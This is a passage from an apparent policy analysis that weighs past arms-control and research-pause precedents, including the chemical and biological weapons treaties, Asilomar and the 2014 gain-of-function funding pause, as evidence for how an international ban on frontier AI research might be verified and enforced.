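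Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not detect violations and would expose defence and trade secrets. That same year, journalists revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet biological bomblet, without live germs, in a project that officials considered lawful defence research. AI safety researchers could face a similar problem under a research ban, since studying a dangerous capability sometimes means building part of it.

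Biological weapons research is the most similar of these cases to AI research. In both fields, small teams can make important discoveries with ordinary equipment, and forbidden work closely resembles useful work. AI restrictions are easier to verify in one respect, because a state that wanted to train a powerful model would still need many specialised chips, whereas a few fermenters can turn a small sample of bacteria into a dangerous quantity.

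### Inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries signed in 1993, has a strong inspection system. Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit the sites, where they can question staff and examine records. Under this system, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents.

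The convention also lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever used this power. A government may fear that an inspection would find nothing and appear to clear the accused country, or that a request would reveal its intelligence sources. The threat of an inspection may still deter some cheating, though nobody can measure how much.

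Like the draft AI agreement, the convention has looser rules for small-scale work. A laboratory can make up to 100 grams a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals for research or medicine without declaring it. This exemption is sensible because an army needs tonnes of a nerve agent. A similar exemption for AI is riskier if eight chips are enough to discover a better training method.

Inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention worked well for what countries declared, but much less well for what they hid. Soviet chemists had created a new family of nerve agents, the Novichoks, through secret research. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the programme, revealed the programme in 1992 and was arrested. The convention bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon, but routine inspections depend on lists of chemicals, and members added Novichoks to the lists only after someone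 used one in an attempted murder in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet UN-backed investigators concluded that its forces used the nerve agent sarin in 2017.

### Restraint by scientists and funders

Recombinant DNA research combines genes from different organisms. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists, headed by Paul Berg of Stanford, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes for antibiotic resistance into bacteria that lacked them. Nobody inspected laboratories, but no one is known to have broken the pause before February 1975, when about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety precautions under which most of the work could resume.

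The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned these ideas into rules for its grant holders in 1976. The first known breach came within a year. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material, and the public found out months later from a report in *Science*.

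Several conditions favoured the Asilomar pause. It was brief, few laboratories could do the experiments, and the scientists who proposed it were giving up their own work. Most depended on public grants and the good opinion of their colleagues, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. But the pause had no influence on people who had rejected its aims. While Western biologists were discussing how to use the new techniques safely, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat to make weapons with them.

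In March 2023, an open letter signed by thousands of people, including AI researchers, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. No leading developer announced a pause. Companies had already invested billions of dollars in AI, and each could expect to fall behind its competitors if it stopped alone.

Funders have more power to restrict research than people who write letters calling for restraint. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at government laboratories, the White House halted new federal funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. The pause affected about 20 projects, and the NIH later let about half of them resume. It ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with a system for reviewing risky proposals. Compliance was simple to check because scientists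 had to tell the NIH what they planned to do and then report their results. But the pause didn't bind foreign laboratories that received no American money, and it only asked private funders to cooperate.

Officials also had to predict the results of experiments. In 2016 the NIH decided that a project on bat coronaviruses, run by the EcoHealth Alliance with a laboratory in Wuhan, was outside the pause, provided the researchers reported any altered virus that grew much better than the original. In 2021 the agency said that one altered virus had made mice sicker and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. Article VIII of the draft AI agreement would define much restricted research by its results, so officials applying it could expect similar disputes. They would have less financial influence than the NIH, because companies pay for most frontier AI research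 themselves.

### What went with success

Restrictions held best when the forbidden act left a trace that other countries could detect on their own, as a nuclear test does. They also held better when a violator needed a large plant or stockpile, although Iraq hid one for years. When few people wanted to break a restriction, it could hold despite poor detection, at least briefly. The recombinant DNA pause held without inspectors because the scientists supported it, whereas the controls on cryptography failed even though exports were often easy to see.

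Large AI training runs share some features with the successful cases, since they need scarce equipment and a lot of power. Small experiments share almost none of these features, and demand for their results is high. The precedents therefore support limits on compute more strongly than a ban on research. They also suggest that a research ban might work better if it focused on large-scale validation, the part of AI research most like a nuclear test.

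Whether a restriction succeeds also depends on its goal. Secrecy and export controls delayed the spread of nuclear and cryptographic knowledge without stopping it. A delay of several years could help if the purpose of a halt is to allow time for safety research, but it would not be enough if a single leaked or rediscovered method could end the halt.

Nine cases can't establish any of this firmly. They aren't independent, since the Soviet Union was a party to several of the agreements, and people remember famous successes and scandals better than minor rules. Even if four similar restrictions had all held and were a random sample, the true success rate could be as low as 47% at the 95% confidence level. Undiscovered violations also look like compliance. If Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad in 1989, the Biological Weapons Convention might have seemed successful for several more years.
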